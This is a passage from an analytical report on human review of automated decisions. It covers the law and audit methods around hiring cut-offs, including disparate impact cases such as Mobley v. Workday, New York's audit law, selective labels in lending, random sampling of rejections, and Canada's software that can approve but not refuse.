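The tests largely agree on authority, which is the easiest of the four to satisfy on paper because an employer can simply write it into a job description. Review time costs money, and none of the rules sets a minimum. But a duty to consider the relevant information implies some minimum, and a reviewer who signs off a case in about a second could not meet it.

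Competence is more complicated than the rules suggest, because a reviewer may know exactly what a score of 0.35 means and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. In Green and Chen's experiment involving defendants, for example, participants couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy. An employer whose reviewers had the same problem could still meet every requirement in the table.

### Who takes the blame

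A legal test for human involvement gives organisations a reason to add humans, and critics disagree about whether this makes anyone more accountable. Ben Green, who co-authored the experiment with defendants, makes the most direct attack in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise that staff must keep their discretion or that their input must be meaningful.

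Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the job the policies give them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that might otherwise have to defend its algorithm can point to the human who checks it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

The evidence for the first flaw is mixed. Michigan's investigators let many unsupported fraud findings stand. But Allegheny County's hotline staff often spotted cases that the tool had scored too low, and the Colorado social workers made better decisions with a score than without one. Both groups knew about the new allegation, which the score left out. People seem able to correct an algorithm when they have information it lacks, so it is too strong to say that they are generally unable to.

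The second flaw can remain even if reviewers are good at their work. In the hiring example, the employer can cite the recruiters' review of 1,200 applications to defend a process that rejected 800 others unread. Better reviewers would make that defence more persuasive without helping the 800 rejected applicants.

Green proposes instead that the agency justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This puts responsibility on the people who chose the system and its thresholds. But the proposal is designed for governments, and private employers have no comparable public to give approval.

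Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

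Elish's account describes the review band better than the automatic zones. A fraud analyst who clears a payment that turns out to be stolen can be identified from the log. Allegheny County's staff must justify overriding the default but not accepting it, which gives a cautious employee a reason to agree with the score. Below a rejection threshold, there is no operator to blame. Michigan's agency, for example, blamed employers instead. Elish's account rests on a few well-known disasters, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

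Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object to how regulators add people to automated decisions, though they take no side on whether software or people should decide. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator worries that an algorithm lacks some human ability, adds a human, and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. But a combined system has problems of its own, such as the effect of the case mix on reviewers' accuracy in the galaxy experiment.

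(The paper also cites Green's survey as evidence that over forty US government policies require human involvement. The 41 documents come from several countries, and some are proposals or guidance.)

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify why a human is involved. The human might be there to correct errors or bias, keep the system going when it fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take responsibility for the outcome. Sometimes the aim is only to slow the process down or preserve a job. These roles need different people at different stages. Having recruiters review only the applications scored between the two thresholds may be sensible if their role is to catch the software's mistakes. It is the wrong arrangement if their role is to protect applicants' dignity, because the applicants who most need a hearing are those about to be rejected.

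Dignity is also the strongest reason to want review even when it makes decisions less accurate. Binns argued in 2020 that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits. A score is based on comparing an applicant with other people who had similar records. Only a person can consider whether a fact that nobody thought to collect, such as a year spent caring for a parent, should change the result. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need this kind of judgement, but cites work that advises against a general right to a human decision.

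One weakness of the argument is that humans generalise too. Recruiters in Cowgill's experiment who turned down applicants from less prestigious colleges were also judging people by the group they resembled. The argument shows at most that a human *can* consider the individual, and a reviewer with a four-minute limit and a coloured label may not. It is also much more persuasive for deciding whether a family needs an investigation, which depends on context and values, than for deciding whether a card payment is stolen, which is mostly a question of fact. A customer at the checkout would probably prefer a quick, accurate answer to a respectful one.

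Respect may not require a human to read every case in advance, either. Article 22 lets people ask for human review afterwards. If 5% of the 800 rejected applicants did so, recruiters would need less than seven hours to read their applications, compared with 133 hours to read all 800. But people can only ask if they know that software rejected them. An employer has no reason to tell them if it believes that reviewing 1,200 other applications exempts the whole process from Article 22.

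## How discrimination law treats an automatic cut-off

Article 22 and its UK successor give people rights that depend on whether a human took part in a decision, but this mostly doesn't matter under US discrimination law. An employer is responsible for a selection practice that excludes a protected group without good reason, whether software or a recruiter applies it. A cut-off is easier to challenge than a recruiter's judgement, though, because it applies one rule to everyone and leaves a record of who passed.

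### The three-step test

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Twenty years later, Congress wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The test has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity between groups.
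2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

The employer may have to justify the cut-off as well as the score. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a transit police force's requirement that applicants run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. The force later met that standard. Other courts have been less strict.

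Under the *Lanning* standard, a threshold that depends on staffing is hard to defend. Suppose an employer rejects everyone below 0.4 because its recruiters have time to read only 1,200 applications. The score may predict performance well, but the employer chose 0.4 to fit its recruiters' workload, and someone who scores 0.39 may be able to do the job.

The third step is difficult for applicants because they rarely know what other models a vendor could have built. Even Bommasani and colleagues could not determine what other models pymetrics could have built.

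Age claims come under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which is more lenient towards employers. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to choose the least harmful option.

### Balanced hires do not excuse an unfair stage

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state of Connecticut required staff who wanted permanent promotion to welfare supervisor to pass a written test. Four Black employees who had already been doing the job provisionally failed it and sued. Shortly before the trial, the state promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed to more than reverse the disparity:

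| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Received a promotion | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that only the final result, or "bottom line", mattered. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help those whom the test had excluded. The state could still try to show that the test was related to the job.

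The dissenting justices argued that the state should be able to use group figures to rebut the claim of discrimination, since the plaintiffs had relied on group figures to prove it. They also noted that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining a test score with other factors in a single decision, because then only the results of that decision count. An employer that uses scores as advice may therefore face less legal risk than one that uses the same scores as a cut-off, even if both reject the same people.

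*Teal* does not mean that an acceptable result at one stage excuses a disparity in the whole process. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the rejection threshold had an impact ratio of 0.82, but the ratio for the whole process was 0.75. Applicants from group B would have to identify the practice responsible, and the obvious candidate is the automatic acceptance threshold, which had a ratio of 0.34.

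The ratio of 0.82 could also count as adverse impact, even though it passes the four-fifths rule. With only 100 applicants from each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 80.

### One threshold for everyone

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to lower the threshold on an employment test for the disadvantaged group alone, although that would be the most direct remedy. Employers may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the US Employment Service, which had been ranking job seekers on an aptitude test only against members of their own racial group.

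The ban applies even if separate thresholds would make the decisions more accurate, for example because the score underrates one group. It could also cover the gender-balanced shortlists that Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated, which require a lower threshold for women when fewer women apply. The Act does not define an "employment related test". Games like pymetrics' almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear whether software that scores résumés does. Even if that software doesn't qualify, Title VII's general ban on treating people differently by race or sex still applies.

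The list does not include age or disability. The Supreme Court has held that the ADEA does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, so employers have more freedom under federal law to set a lower threshold for applicants over 40.

Employers can still choose a lower threshold for everyone. In the two-group example, moving the rejection threshold from −1 to −2 would raise the impact ratio at that stage from 0.82 to about 0.95, although recruiters would have more applications to read. Connecticut had also tried this in *Teal*, setting the pass mark at 65%, apparently to reduce the racial gap, but the gap remained large.

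In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had done well enough. The Court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. Once people have taken the test, the employer may discard the results because of race only if it has strong evidence that using them would expose it to disparate impact liability. An employer therefore has more freedom to compare possible thresholds on past data than to move one after seeing who failed.

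Some courts have let employers treat close scores as ties, a practice called banding, because small differences may reflect only measurement error. A review band can serve a similar purpose if recruiters judge the applications in it on their merits instead of choosing the highest scores first.

### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped using the disparate impact theory. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close all pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

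An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and the three-step test is still in Title VII. Applicants can sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC, even if the agency does nothing with it. But they lose an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records. Someone rejected by a cut-off does not know how many others it rejected or who they were, and now has to persuade a court to order the employer to disclose that information.

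According to Mills, an Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

The most important private case is against Workday, a software vendor whose platform collects and screens job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him. He alleges that Workday's algorithms decide who advances and discriminate by race, age and disability.

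The plaintiff's best-known example is an application he submitted at 12:55 a.m., for which the rejection email arrived at 1:50 a.m. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin found it plausible to infer from such emails that the decisions were automated. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling did not establish that the rejections were automated.

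A rejection that arrives within an hour, in the middle of the night, is good evidence that no recruiter read the application. It is weaker evidence of what the vendor's software did, since an employer's own knockout question could trigger the same rejection email. The difference matters because of how Lin defined a vendor's liability.

Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person performs it. Lin gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the screening, so nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be.

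The ruling does not make a spreadsheet's maker an employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort people by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, and rejected the claim that it was an employment agency because it did not find candidates for employers.

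### Who counts as screened

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

Workday argued that the group had no members because its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. But one of its tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) says that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation. It left the parties to work out which labels would count.

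The two orders together suggest when a vendor might be liable as an agent:

| How the applicant was screened | Could the vendor be liable? |
|---|---|
| The employer's own filter or knockout question, run on the vendor's platform | No |
| The vendor's AI rejects the applicant automatically | Yes, if the practice is discriminatory |
| The vendor's AI gives a low score and a recruiter then rejects the applicant | Yes, if the score contributes to a discriminatory result |
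| The vendor's AI gives a score and the employer sets a cut-off on it | Probably, because the AI produced the score and the employer received it |

The last row describes most of the hiring systems discussed so far, and the court has not ruled on it directly. A vendor could argue that the cut-off is the employer's own filter, like the one in the spreadsheet. The definition in the 2025 order weighs against this argument, because it excludes only people whom the software screened entirely by criteria the employer had chosen.

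Members of the collective can seek a court order against the practice without proving they were qualified. As in *Teal*, the injury is the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. Claims for compensation may require more proof.

The collective also depends on a disputed point of law. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin ruled that the ADEA lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had ruled the opposite in 2016 and 2019, though neither decision binds courts in California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. If a higher court sides with Workday on this point, the federal age claim will fail regardless of how the software works.

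### What survived in 2026, and what Workday says

In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss most of the claims Workday contested. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the claims under California law survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, even without proof that its customers broke the law. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

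A disability claim also survived. It alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff has asthma and is a cancer survivor. *Hidden Workers* found that filters rejecting people with employment gaps are common, and such a filter could raise the same issue without any AI.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

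- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge Workday's role job by job.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.
- There is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data had no ages in it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

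The last argument is weaker than it sounds. People joined the case because employers had rejected or ignored them, so their accounts would be similar even if the features made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. If nobody can link ages to scores, the plaintiffs may not be able to prove the disparity required by the first step of the test, whoever made the decisions.

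Workday's first argument also shows why a uniform cut-off is easier to challenge than recruiters' discretion. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action over promotion decisions that local managers had made at their own discretion, but said that a biased test used on every applicant would be a suitable basis for one. The Workday case looks more like *Wal-Mart* if customers used the labels in hundreds of different ways, and more like the biased test if nearly all of them ignored applicants with low labels.

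Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins the first, people who joined the collective would have to sue individually, which few rejected applicants could afford. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

According to Mills, a lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold, instead alleges that the company profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, which may violate consumer-reporting law. That kind of claim could help someone with an inaccurate score even if the errors affect every group equally.

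### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that rejects everyone below 0.3 without review relies on the score alone. An employer whose recruiters see the score beside a CV can say that they give both equal weight, even if they reject almost everyone with a low score, and an outsider cannot easily check.

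In a 2024 study by researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their recruiters' discretion exempted them. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right.

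Enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. Mills reports that in December 2025 state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" because complaints were misdirected and reviews of published audits were superficial. The city agency responsible has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A year of unlawful use could therefore lead to more than $500,000 in fines if the city detects it.

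### Connecticut's rule on blaming AI

Under a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026, an employer's use of automated decision technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. The law covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

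Mills describes the new law's provision on employer liability as the strictest in any state. It probably changes less than this description suggests, because employers already couldn't generally avoid liability by blaming their tools. In 2024 Lin cited long-standing precedent that employers can't avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory programmes to someone else. The new law may be most useful for settling this point before an employer spends months arguing about it, though applicants still have to prove discrimination.

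### Uncertainty thresholds in UK law

The thresholds discussed so far decide who gets rejected. *Unequal Uncertainty* analyses the UK's Equality Act 2010 and argues that a threshold that decides who gets a different kind of human review can also be discriminatory.

The paper considers systems in which a person makes every decision and usually sees a model's prediction. When the model is too uncertain, a system can either withhold the prediction or show it with a yellow warning flag. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is sure and 1 when it gives each of two outcomes a 50% chance. An entropy threshold of 0.72 would create two thresholds on the score, at about 20% and 80%, and affect the predictions between them.

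The Equality Act distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and an organisation generally cannot justify it. The paper concludes that an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty also depends on factors such as data quality and so is not a close enough substitute for group membership.

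Indirect discrimination is more likely. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose a lender has little data on an ethnic minority, so its model is often uncertain about those applicants. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers, these applicants will more often face longer waits and decisions that vary between officers. The lender can say it wants to prevent mistakes, but it would need evidence that unaided officers make fewer. It would also have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful alternative.

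Flagging the prediction is one such alternative. It keeps everyone in the same process and gives the officer more information, so the paper describes it as legally safer than withholding. Flagging could still be unlawful discrimination if officers refused people whom the model had tentatively approved because of the flag, and did so more often for one group.

The paper also suggests recalibrating the model or setting different uncertainty thresholds for different groups. Group thresholds could amount to direct discrimination because they treat people differently by ethnicity or sex. Recalibration avoids that problem if it corrects the model without applying a separate rule to each group.

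It is uncertain whether flagging improves decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, withholding the AI's estimates for uncertain cases barely changed accuracy. The paper also expresses doubt that human overrides usually help disadvantaged groups. It cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence about lenders, but that research examined judges' bail decisions.

The argument also needs adjusting for systems that automatically decide the cases where the software is confident. Only people in the review band get a human decision, so a job applicant whom the software would otherwise reject gains from being in the band. Being in the band is more clearly a disadvantage where the alternative is a fast approval, as with Universal Credit advances, because honest claimants in the band wait longer for their money.

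UK public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before and while they use such a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the ruling did not require proof of bias. A public body that has no results by ethnicity or sex, such as the DWP for its benefit advances model, may therefore have to show what it did to look for bias.

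Private companies have no equivalent duty to investigate, but the ban on indirect discrimination applies to them whether or not a human makes the decision. A company that adds reviewers to avoid the UK's safeguards on automated decisions can still be liable if the reviewers' overrides put a protected group at a disadvantage the company cannot justify.

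## How automatic decisions can be checked and limited

Discrimination law starts with selection rates, which an employer can count. Employers have a much harder time finding out whether their rejections were right, because they only observe the job performance of people they hire. This is called the selective labels problem. An employer that rejects every applicant who scores below 0.3 can identify its bad hires, but not the rejected applicants who would have been good employees.

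### How the loop works

The problem is easiest to follow in lending, where a loan has a definite outcome:

1. A lender trains a model on past loans and sets a threshold.
2. People apply, and the lender records the same facts about all of them.
3. The lender approves only those who score above the threshold.
4. Over the following months it sees which borrowers repay. It learns nothing about the people it rejected.
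5. It retrains the model on the borrowers and starts again.

If the model overrates some type of applicant, those loans go bad and retraining corrects the mistake. If it underrates them, the lender makes no loans to them, so nothing in the new data can correct it.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a deliberately extreme example to prove how badly a lender can go wrong when it retrains a model only on the applicants it accepted. Every applicant would repay. Ninety percent are of one type and the rest of another, and the model has a single adjustable number, which raises the smaller type's scores by as much as it lowers the larger type's. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, training would set the number to zero and the lender would accept all applicants. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender rejects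 the larger type and sees only the smaller type's repayments, and retraining then pushes the number as high as it can go. The lender now rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its own data show a perfect repayment record.

The loop does not necessarily get worse with each round. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining. The model improved as its data grew, but it never performed as well as a model trained on everyone's outcomes. On average, the share of bad loans among its approvals was 6 percentage points higher than among the other model's.

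The simulated lender would also have badly overestimated how well its model worked. Only 1.4% of the loans the model approved seemed to be bad when it was tested on past borrowers, but the figure was 21% for new applicants.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders cannot observe how rejected applicants would have repaid, so for decades they have tried to estimate it, a practice called "reject inference". According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate gains.

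Kozodoi and colleagues could test the methods properly because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. (Three of the five authors worked there at the time.) The table shows the share of bad loans each approach would produce among the applicants it approves:

| What the lender does with rejected applicants | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|
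| Leaves them out of the training data | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Labels each one by the current model's score | 24.6% |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the whole applicant pool | 23.5% |
| Labels only the clearest cases, in rounds, with a simpler model | 22.1% |

The last method is Kozodoi and colleagues' own. Across all their measures, only four of nine methods did better than leaving rejected applicants out, and counting them all as bad did worst. Rambachan and Roth had shown that counting them this way passes on past bias, and here it would also have cost the lender money.

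No method can recover information the data never contained, so giving more weight to similar borrowers can't help when there are none. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 390,644 applications that LendingClub, a US online lender, received in 2012. In 180,903 of them (46%), the applicant's credit score was below 660, and none of those applicants got a loan.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) similarly concludes that data from a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, cannot identify the difference between accepted and rejected applicants that reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that, over repeated retraining, reject inference methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Only 169 of the German bank's borrowers defaulted, so a model that classified every borrower as safe would be 96% accurate but catch no defaults.

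Human agreement can also substitute for missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using it for types of case that experts consistently decide the same way. This is reasonable if the experts were right, but the model would also learn any prejudice they shared as if it were correct.

Valdrighi and colleagues train the model for the worst case within a range of plausible repayment rates for rejected applicants, instead of guessing a single outcome. They prove a limit on how far the model can be from the right one after one round of retraining. That limit shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the range. Someone still has to supply the range, and the most reliable way to get one is to look at some of the rejected cases.

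### Taking a random sample

An organisation can check its automatic decisions by sending a random sample of them to reviewers who don't see the score, or by accepting a small random share of the people it would have rejected and tracking their outcomes.

Blind review is cheaper and works for any kind of decision. The audit cases should be mixed in with ordinary ones, as in the UK's system for benefit advances, so that reviewers don't know the software has already decided. But this measures how often reviewers disagree with the software, which is not quite how often the software is wrong. Reviewers who apply the same faulty rule as the software will find no errors, which is roughly what happened with many of Michigan's fraud findings.

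Accepting some applicants at random reveals the outcomes of people who would otherwise have been rejected. At Monedo, borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of ordinary loans and 66% of loans granted at random. Monedo usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the mix of applicants was stable, these figures imply that 16% to 27% of the people it rejected would have repaid, an estimate it could not have made from its ordinary records.

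The sample of rejections to recheck has to be random, but not everyone needs the same chance of selection. An employer might recheck one in five rejections just below the threshold and one in fifty among the lowest scores. To estimate the total number of wrong rejections, it would then count each one it finds as five in the first group and fifty in the second.

### How many cases to check

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen automatic decisions and find no errors, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. If the reviewers find one error, they need a sample of about 473 decisions to support the same conclusion.

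The number of cases that need review barely depends on how many decisions the system makes. At five minutes a case, 300 reviews take 25 hours. That is trivial for a bank that makes ten million decisions, but an employer that rejected 600 people would have to reread half of the rejected applications.

To make the same claim about every group, an organisation needs 300 clean cases from each. If a mixed sample of 300 includes only 30 people from a minority, finding no errors among them shows only that their error rate is below about 9.5%. Checking several groups at once requires larger samples, because the chance that at least one passes by luck grows with the number of groups. With four groups, about 440 clean cases from each would keep the overall risk of a false pass to 5%.

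An employer that checks a sample of automatically rejected applicants will probably find some wrong rejections. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, checking 300 rejected applicants who score 0.1 should reveal about 30. It is more useful to test whether the rate of wrong rejections differs between groups. If the rate were 10% in one group and 15% in another, the employer would need nearly 700 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

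Reviewers' mistakes also limit what a sample can show. If they wrongly object to 3% of correct decisions, they will report about nine errors in 300 cases even when the software made none. A second reviewer can check the reported errors, but won't catch errors the first reviewer missed.

### Costs and objections

Accepting applicants at random can be expensive. Monedo's 1,967 random loans produced about 530 more bad debts than the same number of ordinary loans would have. They may also have harmed some borrowers, because a person who can't repay a loan may be worse off than one who never got it.

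*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that randomness can be a source of fairness, if fairness means that everyone deserves an equal chance. On that view, a lottery between two equally placed applicants can be fair, even though it seems unfair. The case for a lottery is strong below a rejection threshold, where applicants would otherwise have no chance at all. It is weaker if places are limited, because an interview given at random then takes a slot from someone with a higher score.

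Withholding action at random to test a scoring system is unacceptable where a mistake would hurt a third party. A child protection agency, for example, can't leave a random share of its highest-scoring children without an investigation to see what happens to them, but it can have someone reread the low-scoring reports it dismissed and investigate if that person finds a reason to.

Employers could also deliberately select some applicants in order to learn from them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) proposes algorithms that do this while also selecting applicants who are likely to do well. The extra interviews would tend to go to people with unfamiliar backgrounds, which could help groups that the employer has rarely hired. However, the results would not directly give the error rate among all rejected applicants, because the people given extra interviews would not be a random sample of that group.

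### Canada: software that can approve but not refuse

An organisation can also limit the harm by letting software approve cases but not refuse them, as Canada's immigration department (IRCC) does. In 2018, the department began using models to sort online applications from China and India and to approve the eligibility of some straightforward ones. It extended this to all other countries in January 2022.

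The department has since applied the same principle to other applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers work permits for people already in Canada, and Immigration News Canada reports that a November 2025 assessment covers study permit extensions. IRCC now automates every step of an approval, including the final decision, for some types of application.

Letting software approve cases but not refuse them removes the worst error, a refusal that no human considered. It also eases the selective labels problem, since officers decide every case that the software does not approve. But people whose cases go to an officer still wait longer for an answer than those the software approves.

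Suppose officers would approve 85% of applicants from each of two groups. The software approves 70% of the first group and 20% of the second in 5 days, because many applicants in the first group have visited before. Everyone else waits 60 days for an officer. The average wait is then 21.5 days for the first group and 49 days for the second, even though the impact ratio for final approvals is 1.

IRCC says that people approved to visit Canada in the previous ten years, for example, may get streamlined processing. People from countries whose citizens Canada has often refused are less likely to have such an approval.

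Machine-learned rules can widen the gap. Some of the department's rules are based on estimates of how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file, so they can inherit officers' bias, as Rambachan and Roth's model predicts. Here that bias would lead to longer waits instead of refusals. The concern is realistic because a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias contributed to low study permit approval rates among French-speaking Africans, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The article adds that no comparable independent review has examined whether the automated triage produces uneven results.

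The slower group may still be better off than before. If everyone waited 70 days before the software took over the routine cases, both groups have gained, provided the department uses the time it saves to shorten the queue.

Delay can do lasting damage, though. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's impact assessment of the visa system with thousands of applicants' Reddit posts. The posts described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies, job offers and family reunions, but the assessment rated such harms as moderate and reversible at most. People with bad experiences are more likely to post, so the study shows the harm delays can cause but not how often it happens.

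Applicants also can't tell which route their file took. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records applicants can obtain don't plainly state whether automated triage was used. The department replied that its tools work under human oversight and that people it refuses get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration, but neither of these helps applicants who are still waiting for a decision.

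Automation bias can also favour applicants who pass an automated check. IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model* warned that officers might check an applicant's admissibility less strictly if they knew that the model had approved the applicant's eligibility. In response, the department planned to pick a random sample of applications twice a week for full manual processing.

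Such a sample can show whether the software approves people it shouldn't. The department could check whether it makes one group wait needlessly by comparing officers' approval rates for each group's queued applications. If officers approve 95% of one group's and 80% of another's, the software is probably holding back too many routine cases from the first group. This check works only if the officers are fair.

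### US rules on medical insurance denials

Several US rules apply the same principle to health insurance. Many treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve them before the patient receives care. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older people, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. Under a broader California law, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a qualified clinician may make that judgement.

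The word "delay" addresses a gap in the Canadian design, where software can't refuse anyone but does affect how long they wait. It is hard to enforce because, if software approves most requests immediately and leaves the rest for a doctor, the remaining patients wait in the doctor's queue and the insurer can say that the software delayed nobody.

A doctor can also formally meet such a rule by signing a denial without considering the patient, as the reported batch denials at Cigna suggest. Payment arrangements can weaken the review too. In January 2026 the federal government began a trial called WISeR, which brings prior authorisation for certain services to traditional Medicare in six states. Private companies screen the requests with AI and other tools, and clinicians must make any decision not to pay. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them and the clinicians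 they employ an incentive to refuse requests.

Faster approvals will probably reach some patients before others. In 2025, large insurers promised to answer at least 80% of electronic approval requests in real time by 2027, provided the requests included all the necessary documents. Patients whose clinics still send faxes or incomplete records would wait longer, whatever their medical need.

### What appeals can and cannot measure

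Neither the number of appeals nor their success rate gives the error rate of an organisation's decisions. Organisations often cite a low number of appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound, while critics dispute this by citing the high success rate of appeals.

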